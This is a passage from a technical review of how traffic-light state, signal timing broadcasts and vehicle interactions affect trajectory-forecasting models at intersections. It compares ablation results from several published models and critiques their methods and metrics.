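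It is also unclear which light states KI-GAN received. SinD records the lights throughout, including the period the model must predict, and the formula for the traffic encoder doesn't specify a time. If the input included frames from that period, it would have shown when the light was going to change, and the experiment would have measured more than the value of the current colour.

### A newer result, and a comparison

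Kong and colleagues ran a newer ablation on V2X-Seq, a dataset from Beijing. Their model takes five seconds of traffic as input and predicts the next five. Removing the traffic-light data raised minADE from 0.53 m to 0.58 m, minFDE from 0.80 m to 0.85 m and the miss rate from 9% to 10%. That data includes the time left before the light changes, so this modest benefit may not come from the colour alone.

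When Kong and colleagues divided the scenes into six groups by number of road users, from fewer than 190 to more than 590, minADE was between 0.5303 m and 0.5309 m in every group. Separate groups of real scenes would normally differ by far more than 0.6 mm, so there may be an error in the evaluation.

The next table compares the ablations. For D2-TPred, the error is the average over the best of 20 forecasts, in pixels.

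| Model | Intersections | Removed along with the colour | Error without | Error with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues' LSTM, with interactions | Many, in six US cities | Nothing | 1.36 m | 1.34 m | 1% |
| Kong and colleagues' V2X-RECT | 28 in Beijing | Time left | 0.58 m | 0.53 m | 9% |
| Zhang and colleagues' D2-TPred | Three in China | Lane, turn, place in line, duration of the light | 20.7 pixels | 16.9 pixels | 18% |
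| Wei and colleagues' KI-GAN | One in Tianjin | Nothing, according to the paper | 0.52 | 0.05 | 90% |

The effect is larger in the experiments with fewer intersections. The four experiments differ in too many ways to establish why, but models memorizing individual intersections could be part of the reason. If a signal has a fixed cycle, a model that has seen the intersection many times can learn what usually follows each colour, while a model that must handle hundreds of intersections can't rely on this as much.

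### Why the effect on Waymo's data is so small

Extra labels and a weak comparison model can explain much of the large effects, but not why the colour of the light helped so little on WOMD. That small benefit has at least four plausible explanations, which these experiments only partly test.

**Missing labels.** Yan and colleagues found about 72% of WOMD's signal states missing or unknown, which limits how much a model can benefit from them. If the benefit were proportional to the share of known states, complete labels would increase it from 2 cm to about 7 cm, or 5% of the error. The 9% benefit that Kong and colleagues found on better-labelled data is roughly in line with that, though their model and dataset are different. None of these experiments tests the effect directly by hiding 72% of the lights in a fully labelled dataset and retraining the same model. Retraining on Yan and colleagues'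 corrected lights would be less informative, because their method uses vehicles' later movements to infer the colour.

**Other vehicles may already indicate the light's colour.** Even without the light's colour, a model can probably predict that a car braking behind a stationary queue will stop. If nearby vehicles can substitute for the light, adding its colour should help more when the model has no data on those vehicles. In Ettinger and colleagues' results, adding it reduced minADE by 2 cm both with and without that data. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the effect was tiny and most of the lights were missing. Each vehicle's own track also provides a clue, since braking suggests that a car may stop even when the model has no data on its neighbours.

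Comparing the first car in each lane with the cars behind it would be more informative. The first car has no car ahead to follow, so the light should matter more for predicting its movements. VTP-TL marks which vehicle is first in line, but Zhang and colleagues don't report separate errors for these vehicles.

**The average includes many vehicles that the light doesn't affect.** About a third of the WOMD scenes that Yan and colleagues processed involve no traffic signals, and in the rest, many vehicles have already crossed the junction or are parked. If the light's colour improved predictions for only one vehicle in twenty, an average gain of 2 cm would mean a gain of 40 cm for each of them. This is plausible, but Ettinger and colleagues don't report separate results for vehicles approaching a signal.

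Yin and colleagues consider the effect of the lights hard to quantify and also show individual cases. In one, a car in a lane for going straight or turning right hasn't slowed down, although the light for going straight is yellow, and their model, I2XTraj, correctly predicts a right turn. In another, a car creeps forward in a lane for left turns and U-turns while the left-turn light is red, and the model correctly predicts a U-turn. So the light can help predict a vehicle's direction as well as whether it will stop. But these are selected examples, and each includes only the best of the model's six forecasts, so they don't show how often the light helps. Across all vehicles, the signal input improved I2XTraj's accuracy by only a few per cent.

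**The current colour doesn't show when the light will change.** WOMD forecasts extend eight seconds ahead, long enough for many lights to change. If a light stays red for 40 seconds and a forecast starts at a random moment in that time, the light will still be red eight seconds later in 80% of cases. A car waiting at the line will usually stay there, but the model could have predicted this from the car being stationary. In the other 20%, the light will turn green and the car may drive off, so telling the model that the light is currently red could even make the forecast worse.

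The same problem occurs with a green light. If the oncoming car in the left-turn example is 60 m from its stop line and the light will turn yellow in one second, the model's input contains only a moving car and a green light. Both suggest that the car will continue, but it will be 45 m from the line when the yellow begins, and about 18% of drivers stop from that distance.

*Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles* (2019) notes that a model without the future signal states can reasonably predict that a vehicle waiting at a light will stay where it is, even if it is about to leave. The researchers tested this by giving their model the signal's timing as well as its colour.

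## Experiments that tell the model when the light will change

A car waiting at a red light looks the same whether the light will turn green in a third of a second or in half a minute. In a recorded example that Oh and Peng show in *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles*, a car was standing 13 m from a red light when the forecast began. The light turned green 0.35 s later and the car drove off, so a forecast that it would stay still was wrong almost from the start. If a driver sets off one second after such a change and accelerates at 2 m/s², the car will have travelled 13 m by the end of a five-second forecast, whereas it won't have moved if the light turns green after 30 s.

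Predicting several modes only partly solves this. A model can predict one future in which the car stays and another in which it leaves, but the departure time is still a guess. If the car in this example left one second later, it would be about 6 m further back after five seconds.

In *Edge Learning of Vehicular Trajectories at Regulated Intersections*, Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues trained an LSTM on 80 minutes of drone video from an intersection in Nicosia, Cyprus. Giving the model the colours of the lights reduced its average error three seconds ahead from 1.30 m to 1.09 m and noticeably improved predictions for cars braking for a red. But even with the colours, the model had the most difficulty predicting when a queued car would first move. In simulated traffic from Luxembourg, the colours cut the three-second error by only 8% and slightly increased the one-second error.

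### What a traffic light can broadcast

The controller that switches the lights usually has more information about the next change than a camera can detect. Some signals broadcast this information by radio, a form of vehicle-to-infrastructure communication (V2I). In the system that Utah's transportation department describes (Utah DOT, 2026), a roadside unit sends a signal phase and timing (SPaT) message, a MAP message that describes the layout of the intersection, and corrections that help vehicles determine their own position. Equipment in the vehicle processes the messages and warns the driver if necessary.

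These messages can cover every approach, so a vehicle waiting to turn left doesn't have to infer the oncoming light from its own. *V2X-LLM* (2025) includes a logged example in which one lane had 3.38 s of its clearance period left. In the left-turn example, the oncoming car is 3 s from its stop line. If its yellow light had 3.38 s left, the autonomous vehicle would know that the car could still enter the intersection before the red.

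The type of signal determines how precise the timing can be. A fixed-time signal follows a schedule, so its controller can give an exact countdown. An actuated signal uses detectors to extend a green while cars keep arriving, up to a limit. Its controller may be able to give only the earliest and latest times at which the light could change.

SPaT messages therefore have separate fields for the earliest, latest and most likely end of the current state, and another for confidence. In a sample message from the documentation of Mobilidata, a Flemish traffic-data programme, the time stamps put the most likely change about 2 s after the message and the latest possible change about 54 s after it. The earliest time and the confidence are missing. A forecasting model that treated the likely time as certain would predict an almost immediate change, although the light might not change for nearly a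 minute.

Adaptive signals are even harder to predict. In *HONEST-CAV* (2026), a learned controller uses current traffic to set the timing of each cycle only when the previous one ends, so the system has to predict its own signals. It combines a prediction based on current traffic with the timing of past cycles, and gives the traffic-based prediction more weight as the cycle goes on. Twenty seconds into an 80-second cycle, that prediction gets a quarter of the weight.

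Where traffic lights don't broadcast their timing, researchers can estimate it from the movements of vehicles that report their positions. *Traffic Signal Phase and Timing Estimation with Large-Scale Floating Car Data* (2025) reports a test at 10,000 randomly chosen intersections in China. The estimates of the signal phase were accurate to within 5 s in 76.4% of cases and to within 3 s in 69.6%. This accuracy may be good enough to advise a driver on speed, but an error of 3 s is nearly as long as the yellow light in the left-turn example.

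### Giving a model the light's future

Oh and Peng tested how much knowing the light's timing in advance could help prediction. They used recordings from 50 cars that passed through one intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan, between 2015 and 2017. The cars logged their own positions and speeds and those of the vehicle in front, and radio equipment at the intersection provided the state of the light.

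Their model predicts a driver's next acceleration from two seconds of the car's speed and distance to the light, together with the time of day, the car in front, the colour of the light and how long it has had that colour. A simple calculation then moves the car forward by a fifth of a second:

$$v_{n+1} = v_n + a_n\,\Delta t, \qquad s_{n+1} = s_n + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_n + v_{n+1})\,\Delta t,$$

where $v$ is speed, $s$ is distance travelled, $a$ is the predicted acceleration and $\Delta t$ is 0.2 s. The model repeats this 25 times for a five-second forecast. At each step it receives the colour that the light will have at that moment, so a waiting car can start to move in the forecast when its light turns green.

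Oh and Peng trained four versions of the model, with and without information about the light and the car in front. The table gives the average error in the final position, in metres. All rows are for 5 s forecasts except the last, which is for 15 s.

| Light during the forecast | Cases | Light and car in front | Light only | Car in front only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 688 | 3.28 | 2.34 | 4.47 | 3.51 |
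| Red | 1,909 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 6.74 |
| Green, then yellow | 68 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 5.01 | 2.59 |
| Yellow, then red | 81 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 1.98 | 2.29 |
| Red, then green | 362 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 8.53 |
| Green, yellow, then red (15 s) | 32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 14.65 | 104.81 |

The version with only the light was generally the best. Oh and Peng report that over 5 s its errors were roughly 1.5 to 30 times smaller than those of the versions without the light, and over 15 s they were 9 to 150 times smaller.

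The largest of these ratios come from comparisons with the version that had neither input. That version used only the car's own recent motion and the time of day, which give little indication that a moving car will stop. Compared with the version that used data on the car in front, using data on the light made the final error 1.6 to 6 times smaller over 5 s and 21 times smaller over 15 s. The 15-second result is based on only 32 cases, all of which end with the light red, when the position of a car stopped at the line is easy to predict.

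The improvement is smaller when only one input changes at a time. When both versions of the model had data on the car in front, adding data on the light reduced the final error from about 1.7 m to 1.0 m, or roughly 40%, averaged over all the five-second cases. It didn't help in the cases where the light went from yellow to red.

Even the 40% can't be attributed to timing alone, because the versions without the future colours weren't given the current colour either. Oh and Peng would have needed a fifth version, given only the current colour, to isolate the effect of timing. The future colours also presumably came from the recordings, which would make the countdown always correct. A real broadcast from an actuated signal would be less certain.

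The model needs the future positions of the car in front, which Oh and Peng predicted with a separate model that knew the light's future. If they used the same predictions in the version without the light, that version got some of the timing information through those predictions, which may also have made the effect look smaller. That could explain why this version was off by only half a metre on average when the light went from red to green, although Oh and Peng also show one such case in which its forecast was badly wrong.

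Including the car in front often made the forecasts worse. On a steady green, for example, it raised the final error from 2.34 m to 3.28 m when the model had information about the light. Oh and Peng blame errors in the predicted movement of that car, which carry over into the forecast for the car behind. Neighbouring vehicles could still be useful as an input, since a model that used only their observed motion would avoid this particular problem.

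The experiment covers only speed and distance along the lane for cars going straight on, so it doesn't test whether timing helps to predict turns. Knowing when the light will change also doesn't determine what a driver will do. In one yellow-light case, the model predicted a stop, but the driver went through after the light had turned red. Oh and Peng built another version that predicts probabilities for stopping and going, and its predictions included the driver's actual choice. It took 5 to 10 s to generate 1,000 possible futures on a laptop, far too slow for driving, although they expected parallel computing to shorten this considerably.

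### Forecasting from the roadside

Yin and colleagues' forecasting model, I2XTraj, runs on a roadside unit at the intersection. It predicts the movements of every vehicle it can detect and sends the predictions to any vehicle that subscribes. Raised sensors can detect cars hidden from an autonomous vehicle, for example behind a lorry. Subscribing vehicles don't have to send anything back or use the same software.

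The roadside unit receives the remaining time directly from the signal. I2XTraj converts it into a number between −1 and 1 with the formula

$$PE = \sin\!\left(\frac{t}{T\,(1/3)^d}\right),$$

where $t$ is the time left, $T$ is the longest cycle of the signal, and $d$ is 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for yellow. With a 90-second cycle, a red with 30 s left gives $\sin(30/90) = 0.33$. A green with 30 s left gives $\sin(30/30) = 0.84$, and a yellow with 3 s left gives $\sin(3/10) = 0.30$.

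Yin and colleagues write that using the longest cycle generally keeps the values monotonic, so more time left would always give a higher value. A sine rises only until its argument reaches $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. The argument for red can't exceed 1, so the claim is correct for red. For green, the claim holds only while the time left is at most 52% of the cycle, and for yellow the limit is 17%. Yellows are nearly always shorter than that, but the green on a main road can last more than half the cycle. With a 90-second cycle, a green with 60 s left and one with 34 s left both give 0.91.

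This flaw probably does little harm to a five-second forecast, because neither light is about to change. The formula also gives the same value for different colours. A red with 30 s left and a green with 10 s left are both 0.33, so the model must distinguish the colours another way, presumably by storing a separate value for each. The value also speeds up only slightly as the time runs out, because a sine is almost a straight line near zero. With the same 90-second cycle, the value for red changes only about 6% faster at the end than with 30 s left. Yin and colleagues expect a much larger increase, which would help the model detect an imminent change.

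Yin and colleagues tested the model on V2X-Seq, the recordings from 28 intersections in Beijing, using five seconds of history to forecast the next five. Removing the light raised the final error of joint forecasts from 1.12 m to 1.21 m, and that of forecasts for single vehicles from 1.49 m to 1.53 m. They put the light's overall benefit at 2.6% to 7.4%. This is small, but removing the map raised the final error of joint forecasts even less, to 1.14 m. As in Oh and Peng's experiment, they removed the colour and the countdown together.

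The countdown appears to help in two of the examples. In one, a slow car speeds up because its green is about to end, although its low speed could easily suggest that it will stop. In the other, a driver sets off during the last second of a red, so a forecast based on the colour alone would be wrong.

### Why one gain is so much larger

Differences in scoring probably explain much of the gap between Oh and Peng's 40% and Yin and colleagues' few per cent. Yin and colleagues score only the best of I2XTraj's six forecasts, which can hide the benefit of knowing the light. Oh and Peng's main model makes a single forecast, so a wrong guess about the light counts fully towards its error. The model from Nicosia also made a single forecast, and colour alone reduced its three-second error by 16%.

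The models also differed in what other information they received. Without data about the light, I2XTraj still had five seconds of history, a detailed map and the movements of all the vehicles around the intersection, which can partly substitute for data about the light. Oh and Peng's model had data on at most one other vehicle.

How the models received the timing may also matter. Oh and Peng supplied the correct colour for every future step at one familiar intersection. I2XTraj receives a countdown and has to learn what happens when it reaches zero, across 28 intersections with different layouts. A direct test would score only I2XTraj's most probable forecast for vehicles whose light is about to change, first with the colour alone and then with the countdown.

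### Missing and late data

A roadside forecast is useful only if it arrives in time. When Yin and colleagues randomly deleted half of the recorded history, the joint minADE rose from 0.52 m to 0.60 m, compared with 0.55 m when they removed the traffic-light input. Deleting a tenth of the history made almost no difference.

Delay had a larger effect:

| Delay | Joint minADE | Joint minFDE |
|---|---|---|
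| 0 ms | 0.52 m | 1.12 m |
| 100 ms | 0.55 m | 1.10 m |
| 300 ms | 0.71 m | 1.14 m |
| 500 ms | 0.95 m | 1.26 m |

The model needs 112 ms to compute a forecast, not counting transmission time. Yin and colleagues consider the forecasts reliable with delays of up to 400 ms, but at 400 ms the average error has risen by more than half, to 0.82 m.

The average error grew much faster than the final error. For single vehicles at 500 ms, the average error was 1.87 m and the final error was 1.73 m, so the early part of the forecast must have been less accurate than the end. This is a serious weakness for collision avoidance, because an autonomous vehicle has to brake or commit to a turn within the next second or two. Its own sensors would be a better guide to that period.

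Delays may also vary with traffic. Kim, Neff and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeVTP*, studied forecasting on small roadside computers and found that much of the computing time goes into working out which vehicles might affect one another. This time grows as traffic gets denser, so they limit the number of neighbours considered for each vehicle. They tested this only on highways, but a busy intersection could also slow forecasts down, just when they matter most.

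### Collision warnings from the roadside

A roadside unit can also compare the forecasts for two vehicles and warn them of a collision. *Edge-Assisted ML-Aided Uncertainty-Aware Vehicle Collision Avoidance At Urban Intersections* (Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for this that runs on a computer in the 5G mobile network. Vehicles report their position and speed ten times a second. One LSTM predicts where each vehicle will be over the next three seconds, and others predict a range that should contain about 80% of its possible positions along each axis.

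A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then classifies whether two vehicles are on a collision course. The range of possible paths matters because two cars can be in danger even if their most likely paths stay apart. To limit false alarms, the system sends a warning only after three positive results in a row.

Selvaraj and colleagues tested the system on simulated traffic at one intersection in Luxembourg and one in Monaco. It detected all 39 collisions in the Luxembourg test data and all 51 in the Monaco data. It gave 30 false alarms in 45,674 checks of vehicle pairs in Luxembourg, and 34 in 69,712 in Monaco. An older method based on simpler predictions missed three of the 90 collisions and gave 605 false alarms.

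About 40% of the warnings were false, even though the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. The share would be far higher in real traffic, because real drivers crash much less often than the simulated ones, which produced 197 colliding pairs in five hours in the full Luxembourg data. At a real intersection with a few crashes a year, nearly every warning would be false at this false-alarm rate. Some false alarms would still be reasonable, since 31 of the 34 in Monaco involved vehicles that passed within 5 m of each other.

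A warning prevents a collision only if

$$T_x + T_d + T_p + T_r + T_a < T_c,$$

where $T_c$ is the time until the collision. The terms on the left are the times for transmission ($T_x$), detection ($T_d$), processing in the vehicle ($T_p$), the driver's reaction ($T_r$) and braking to a stop ($T_a$). Selvaraj and colleagues assume at most 18 ms for transmission, 23 ms for detection and 400 ms for processing. A human driver adds about 0.7 s on average, and an automated vehicle adds nothing. At 12 m/s, an automated vehicle would therefore travel about 5 m before braking, compared with 13 m for a human driver.

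Every automated vehicle in the simulation stopped in time with emergency braking at 9 m/s², but one collision still happened in Monaco with human drivers. With gentler braking at 4.5 m/s², one collision happened at each intersection, both because a driver had suddenly braked hard. Neither intersection had traffic lights, so these results don't show how well the system would work where most drivers expect a red light to stop cross traffic.

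In *Segment-Based Trajectory Prediction and Risk Assessment for RSU-assisted CAVs at Signalized Intersections*, Cao, Shangguan and colleagues (2025) gave their SegNet model the light's colour, the time left before it changes and each vehicle's distance to the crosswalk. They trained it on about an hour of drone video from a large intersection in Orlando, Florida. When predicting five seconds ahead, SegNet had an error of 2.68 m, compared with 4.19 m for the best rival model. They didn't test SegNet without the light data, and the rivals differed from it in many other ways, so these results don't show how much the light data helped.

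A simulated car was then steered through the intersection 1,000 times using each model's forecasts. A tenth of the surrounding vehicles ignored the risk of a collision. The car hit another vehicle in 0.6% of runs with SegNet and in 3.0% to 4.9% with the other models. With SegNet it also drove more slowly, averaging 5.8 m/s against 6.6 m/s or more, and committed no traffic violations. With the other models it committed violations in at least 23% of runs. Much of SegNet's advantage may therefore come from stopping at red lights rather than from better predicting what other vehicles will do.

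In a separate test, another vehicle ran a red light, and the car crashed with every model, including SegNet. The training data contained no examples of vehicles running red lights. The car avoided the collision once Cao and colleagues added a module that calculated the risk and planned a new path. They don't report how often their warnings would be false.

### How many lights broadcast, and who answers for errors

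There seems to be no up-to-date official count of American traffic lights that broadcast their timing. USDOT's *Operational Connected Vehicle Deployments in the U.S.* (2022) lists projects by state, but its map was last updated in May 2022. METRO Magazine reports that Georgia has connected-vehicle technology at more than 1,200 signalized intersections, though some of them may not send usable timing. According to ITS America's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, a project in Maricopa County, Arizona, includes 750 signalized intersections but only about 400 vehicles. A forecasting model for general use therefore has to work without timing broadcasts.

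The messages aren't fully consistent yet. ITE's *CTI 4501 SPaT Implementation Guide*, a proposed draft from January 2026, tries to resolve ambiguities that early users found. SAE's matching test guidance, the *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide*, was also still a draft in February 2026. The *V2I SA Task 15 Interim Report* (2019) from CAMP, a research group of carmakers, describes faults in the broadcast time to the next phase and a light wrongly reported as flashing red. It recommends comparing each broadcast with the raw data from the signal controller.

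A vehicle can use a digital signature to check that a message came from an authorized roadside unit and wasn't altered on the way, but the countdown may still be wrong, because a faulty or compromised unit can sign a false one. If a false countdown contributes to a crash, the road agency, the equipment supplier and the company whose vehicle relied on it could all be liable. USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), the federal plan to speed up deployment, has no legal force, so it can't settle how they would share responsibility.

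A vehicle can reduce the danger by letting the broadcast make it more cautious but never less. In the left-turn example, the vehicle would treat a message that the oncoming light will stay green as a reason to wait. Even after a message that the light is about to turn red, it would not turn until the oncoming car had visibly begun to brake. This protects against a false countdown but gives up much of the early warning that made the countdown attractive.

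## Experiments on interaction between vehicles

Even if an autonomous vehicle knew exactly when every light would change, it would still have to predict how drivers respond to one another. For example, when a light turns green, the sixth driver in a queue can't start until the fifth has.

The most common interaction at a light is one car following another. In the traffic-camera data that Lin and Thomas published, the sixth car in a queue crossed the line about 10 seconds after the first, so its movements depend on the cars ahead for longer than WOMD's eight-second prediction horizon.

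On a permissive left turn, two drivers have to settle who goes first, and they don't always follow the traffic rules. In Chen and colleagues' recordings from Xuancheng, the vehicle going straight yielded in 45% of encounters. Drivers turning right on red have to merge into traffic that has a green light. They usually wait for a gap, but if they pull out too early, the cars behind have to brake.

When a car runs a red light, drivers with a green light have to react to it. Recordings contain few examples of this, so a model has to learn from other situations that drivers brake for a car crossing their path.

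### How a model includes neighbours

Pooling, which KI-GAN uses, is the simplest method, but its result no longer shows which neighbour contributed what.

A graph keeps the neighbours separate, but information moves only one link per round. If each car in a queue is linked only to the car directly ahead, it takes five rounds for information about the first car to reach the sixth car's vector. Attention links every vehicle to every other at once, with learned weights, so the sixth car's vector can take in information directly from the first car, and also from a parked car across the street.

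All three methods use what the neighbours have done so far. A model can use them and still forecast each vehicle's future separately.

### Why separate forecasts can contradict each other

As Distelzweig explains in *Driving is a Game* (2025), a marginal forecast for one vehicle averages over everything the others might do. A joint forecast gives mutually consistent futures for several vehicles.

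Suppose two cars are approaching the same conflict point and exactly one will yield, with either equally likely to do so. Each car then goes first with probability 0.5, and a perfect marginal forecast gives that probability for both. The table shows what happens if a planner combines the two forecasts as though they were independent.

| Outcome | From independent forecasts | In reality |
|---|---|---|
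| Both go | 25% | 0% |
| Only the first car goes | 25% | 50% |
| Only the second car goes | 25% | 50% |
| Both wait | 25% | 0% |

Half of the probability is on outcomes that never happen, including a crash. This error doesn't affect marginal scores, because each forecast is correct by itself. Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, warn that an autonomous vehicle may respond to such forecasts by braking needlessly hard or driving far too cautiously.

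Two vehicles' movements can be correlated even when their drivers don't react to each other. Suppose two cars are waiting side by side at a red light that has a 50% chance of changing in the next few seconds. Forecasting each car independently gives a 50% chance that one leaves and the other stays, although they will nearly always both leave or both stay.

### Ways to forecast vehicles together

The method that needs the least computation combines the vehicles' marginal forecasts. With $K$ modes for each of $N$ vehicles, the number of combinations is $K^N$, which is 36 for two vehicles with six modes each but about 1.7 million for eight. MTR++, a successor to MTR, multiplies the probabilities within each combination and keeps the combinations with the highest products. Konstantinidis and colleagues avoid listing every combination by adding one vehicle at a time and keeping only the most probable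 partial combinations. But a product of probabilities doesn't account for conflicts between trajectories. In the example above, "both go" would rank as high as either of the correct answers. JFP, another model, adds a score for how well each pair of trajectories fits together.

A second method changes the training. Scene Transformer groups the first forecast for every vehicle into one scene, the second into another, and so on. Training then picks the best whole scene,

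$$k^* = \arg\min_k \sum_{n=1}^{N} d(\hat y_n^k, y_n),$$

where $\hat y_n^k$ is the forecast for vehicle $n$ in scene $k$ and $y_n$ is its recorded path. A scene in which both cars go never matches a recording in which one yields, so the scenes tend to become consistent.

A sampling model instead draws random numbers that represent all the drivers' intentions and converts them into one scene, then repeats this for as many scenes as time allows. MotionDiffuser starts from random trajectories and gradually removes the noise from them, which takes 409 ms according to *RetroMotion*. A car at 15 m/s travels about 6 m in that time.

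Generating predictions step by step, as MotionLM does, lets the vehicles respond to one another within the predicted future. If one car edges into the junction after half a second, the other can start braking in the next step. This resembles how drivers negotiate, but the model has to compute the steps one after another.

### Who influences whom

Rowe, Ethier and colleagues (2022), in *FJMP*, split a joint forecast into a chain of simpler ones. (Wei and colleagues used this model as a comparison for KI-GAN.) For each pair of vehicles whose paths conflict, the one that reaches the conflict point first is the influencer and the other is the reactor. The model forecasts influencers first, then forecasts each reactor given its influencers' predicted paths:

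$$P(Y \mid X, C) = \prod_{n} P\big(Y_n \mid Y_{\text{pa}(n)}, X, C\big).$$

Here $Y_n$ is the future motion of vehicle $n$, $\text{pa}(n)$ is the set of vehicles that influence it, $X$ is the past motion of all vehicles and $C$ is the map.

In the left-turn example, the oncoming car has an 82% chance of going through. Suppose a human driver is now making the turn, and goes in 5% of cases if the oncoming car keeps going and in 90% if it stops. The chance that both go is then $0.82 \times 0.05$, or about 4%. The turning driver's overall chance of going is about 20%, so multiplying independent forecasts for the two vehicles would have given about 17%.

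Rowe and colleagues train the model to predict which vehicle influences the other, using labels generated from the recorded futures. If two vehicles occupy the same place within a short time of each other, the one that arrives first counts as the influencer. This rule sometimes gets the cause wrong. For example, a driver who hurries through a turn because a car is approaching counts as the influencer, although that driver was the one reacting. The model also chooses one direction of influence per pair and uses it for all six predicted futures. This seems a poor fit for a yellow light, where the main uncertainty may be which vehicle goes first.

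The factorized model had a final error of 1.96 m on Argoverse 2, compared with 2.00 m for a version that forecasts all the vehicles at once. Among interacting vehicles that a constant-velocity forecast missed by at least 5 m, the errors were 3.84 m and 3.95 m. Both gains are small, and they disappeared when Rowe and colleagues left out an extra training task that taught the encoder to anticipate future motion.

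Keeping only the strongest links produced 75% fewer links than an older labelling rule, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also cut computing time from 62 ms to 38 ms, though the version without factorization needed only 10 ms. The model has to process a line of cars one after another, so Rowe and colleagues list long lines in congestion as a weakness. Such lines are normal at traffic lights.

### What neighbours add on Waymo's data

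In the ablation by Ettinger and colleagues, adding interactions to a model with a map helped nine times as much as adding traffic-light states. The comparison is biased towards interactions, because most of the light states were missing, whereas Waymo's sensors track nearly every vehicle close enough to matter.

Their results without a map suggest that neighbouring cars also help because their tracks show where the lanes run and which way traffic flows, which partly replaces a map. Interactions alone reduced minADE from 2.63 m to 1.67 m, nearly as much as the map alone did. Once the model had a map, adding interactions reduced minADE by only 18 cm. Probably only some of that 18 cm comes from predicting how drivers respond to one another.

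Ettinger and colleagues also trained their simplest LSTM, which had no map, lights or interaction graph, to forecast the members of interacting pairs either separately or jointly. The table gives the minADE for pairs of vehicles.

| Horizon | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.65 m | 0.65 m |
| 5 s | 1.66 m | 1.59 m |
| 8 s | 4.16 m | 3.81 m |

At three seconds, a vehicle's position probably depends mostly on its current motion, and one driver's choice has had little time to affect another's path. At eight seconds, joint training reduces the error by 8%. But the joint model also had the other vehicle's past motion as input, which the separate model lacked. Adding the interaction graph alone to the separately trained model cut the eight-second error to 2.89 m, a much larger gain, so some or all of the benefit attributed to joint training may come from the extra input.

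### Newer joint forecasts

*RetroMotion* gives a cleaner comparison of separate and joint forecasts because both come from one model with the same inputs. The model first forecasts each vehicle's movement separately, then a second stage uses those forecasts to produce joint ones. On WOMD's interacting pairs, the joint forecasts had an mAP of 0.244, compared with 0.180 for the separate ones, and minFDE fell from 2.01 m to 1.87 m. Part of the gain may come from the second stage's extra computation.

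*JAM* (2025) uses a similar two-stage design. Its first stage sorts the separate forecasts by type of trajectory, so that unlikely manoeuvres also reach the joint stage.

The next table shows test results that *RetroMotion* lists for models using the methods above. The overlap rate is the share of cases in which the most confident joint forecast has one road user passing through another.

| Model | Method | mAP | minFDE | Overlap rate |
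|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Transformer | Training on whole scenes | 0.119 | 2.19 m | 20.7% |
| MotionDiffuser | Sampling | 0.195 | 1.95 m | 20.0% |
| JFP | Recombination with pair scores | 0.205 | 1.99 m | 18.4% |
| MotionLM | Stepwise generation | 0.218 | 2.01 m | 18.2% |
| MTR++ | Recombination | 0.233 | 1.95 m | 16.7% |
| *RetroMotion*, single model | Separate, then joint | 0.240 | 1.96 m | 20.2% |

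MTR++ has the lowest overlap rate in the table, although it only combines separate forecasts. According to Rowe and colleagues, the original MTR makes a rough forecast of every vehicle's future and uses it when modelling interactions. If MTR++ does the same, its separate forecasts can take likely conflicts into account before it combines them, unlike those of the naive method in the earlier example.

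The overlap rates are far higher than collision rates on real roads. They include overlaps with any road user visible at the start, not just between the two vehicles in the pair, and a model that coordinates only those two can still predict a path for one of them that overlaps with another road user. *RetroMotion*'s joint stage raised mAP by about a third but reduced overlaps only from 22.0% to 20.2%.

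Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, tested more directly whether joint models predict which car goes first. They measured the total rotation of an imaginary line from one car to the other, which turns clockwise or anticlockwise depending on which car yields. They used simulations to find the moment when the order could no longer change, and scored only forecasts made before then.

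All four models tested on nuScenes sometimes predicted only one order of passing, and some forecasts were still wrong just before the order became inevitable. A small distance error can hide a wrong passing order. If a forecast has a turning car set off a second too early, the predicted position may be off by only a metre or two at first, but the car is predicted to cross in front of oncoming traffic instead of behind it. The test leaves out ordinary following and waiting at lights, so the results are most relevant to permissive turns and merges.

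### Measuring influence

Ettinger and colleagues measured influence by asking how much the forecast for one vehicle changes once the model knows another's actual future. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a simple choice is

$$D = \sum_b P(b \mid a)\,\ln\frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)},$$

where $a$ is what the first vehicle does and $b$ runs over the options of the second. If the two are unrelated, $P(b \mid a) = P(b)$ and $D$ is zero. Suppose the second car has a 50% chance of going, which drops to 2% once the model knows that the first car goes. Then $D$ is about 0.6.

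In WOMD's set of interacting pairs, 73% had a divergence above 10 and 45% had one above 50, compared with 48% and 28% in the standard validation set. So the selected pairs seem more strongly linked than typical ones.

The numbers are much larger than 0.6 because the model forecasts exact positions, not just whether a vehicle goes or waits. If a forecast position has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the new information shifts it by a distance $s$, the divergence is $s^2/2\sigma^2$. A shift of 2 m with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 m gives a divergence of 8. A high value can therefore mean that a forecast with a small $\sigma$ moved by a couple of metres, while the driver's decision stayed the same.

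Traffic lights cause a more serious problem for this measure. If we learn that one of the two cars waiting side by side at a red light will drive off in three seconds, we can infer that the light is about to turn green, so the forecast for the other car changes completely. The measure would treat this as strong influence, though neither driver affects the other. This may help explain why nearly half of the pairs in the standard set exceed 10. It is also another way that neighbouring vehicles can substitute for information about the light.

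### Using the light to choose neighbours

Kong and colleagues' model, V2X-RECT, uses the traffic light to select which interactions to consider. When it updates a vehicle's vector, it uses information from another vehicle only if the same signal controls both. The attention step also uses the time left before the light changes. The idea is that cars under one signal start and stop together and many other nearby vehicles are irrelevant, so leaving those out saves computation in scenes with hundreds of road users.

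The ablations on V2X-Seq, the Beijing dataset, removed one component at a time.

| Version | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.53 m | 0.80 m | 9% |
| No traffic-light data | 0.58 m | 0.85 m | 10% |
| No attention between vehicles in the encoder | 0.64 m | 0.92 m | 12% |
| No attention to the map in the encoder | 0.73 m | 1.19 m | 13% |

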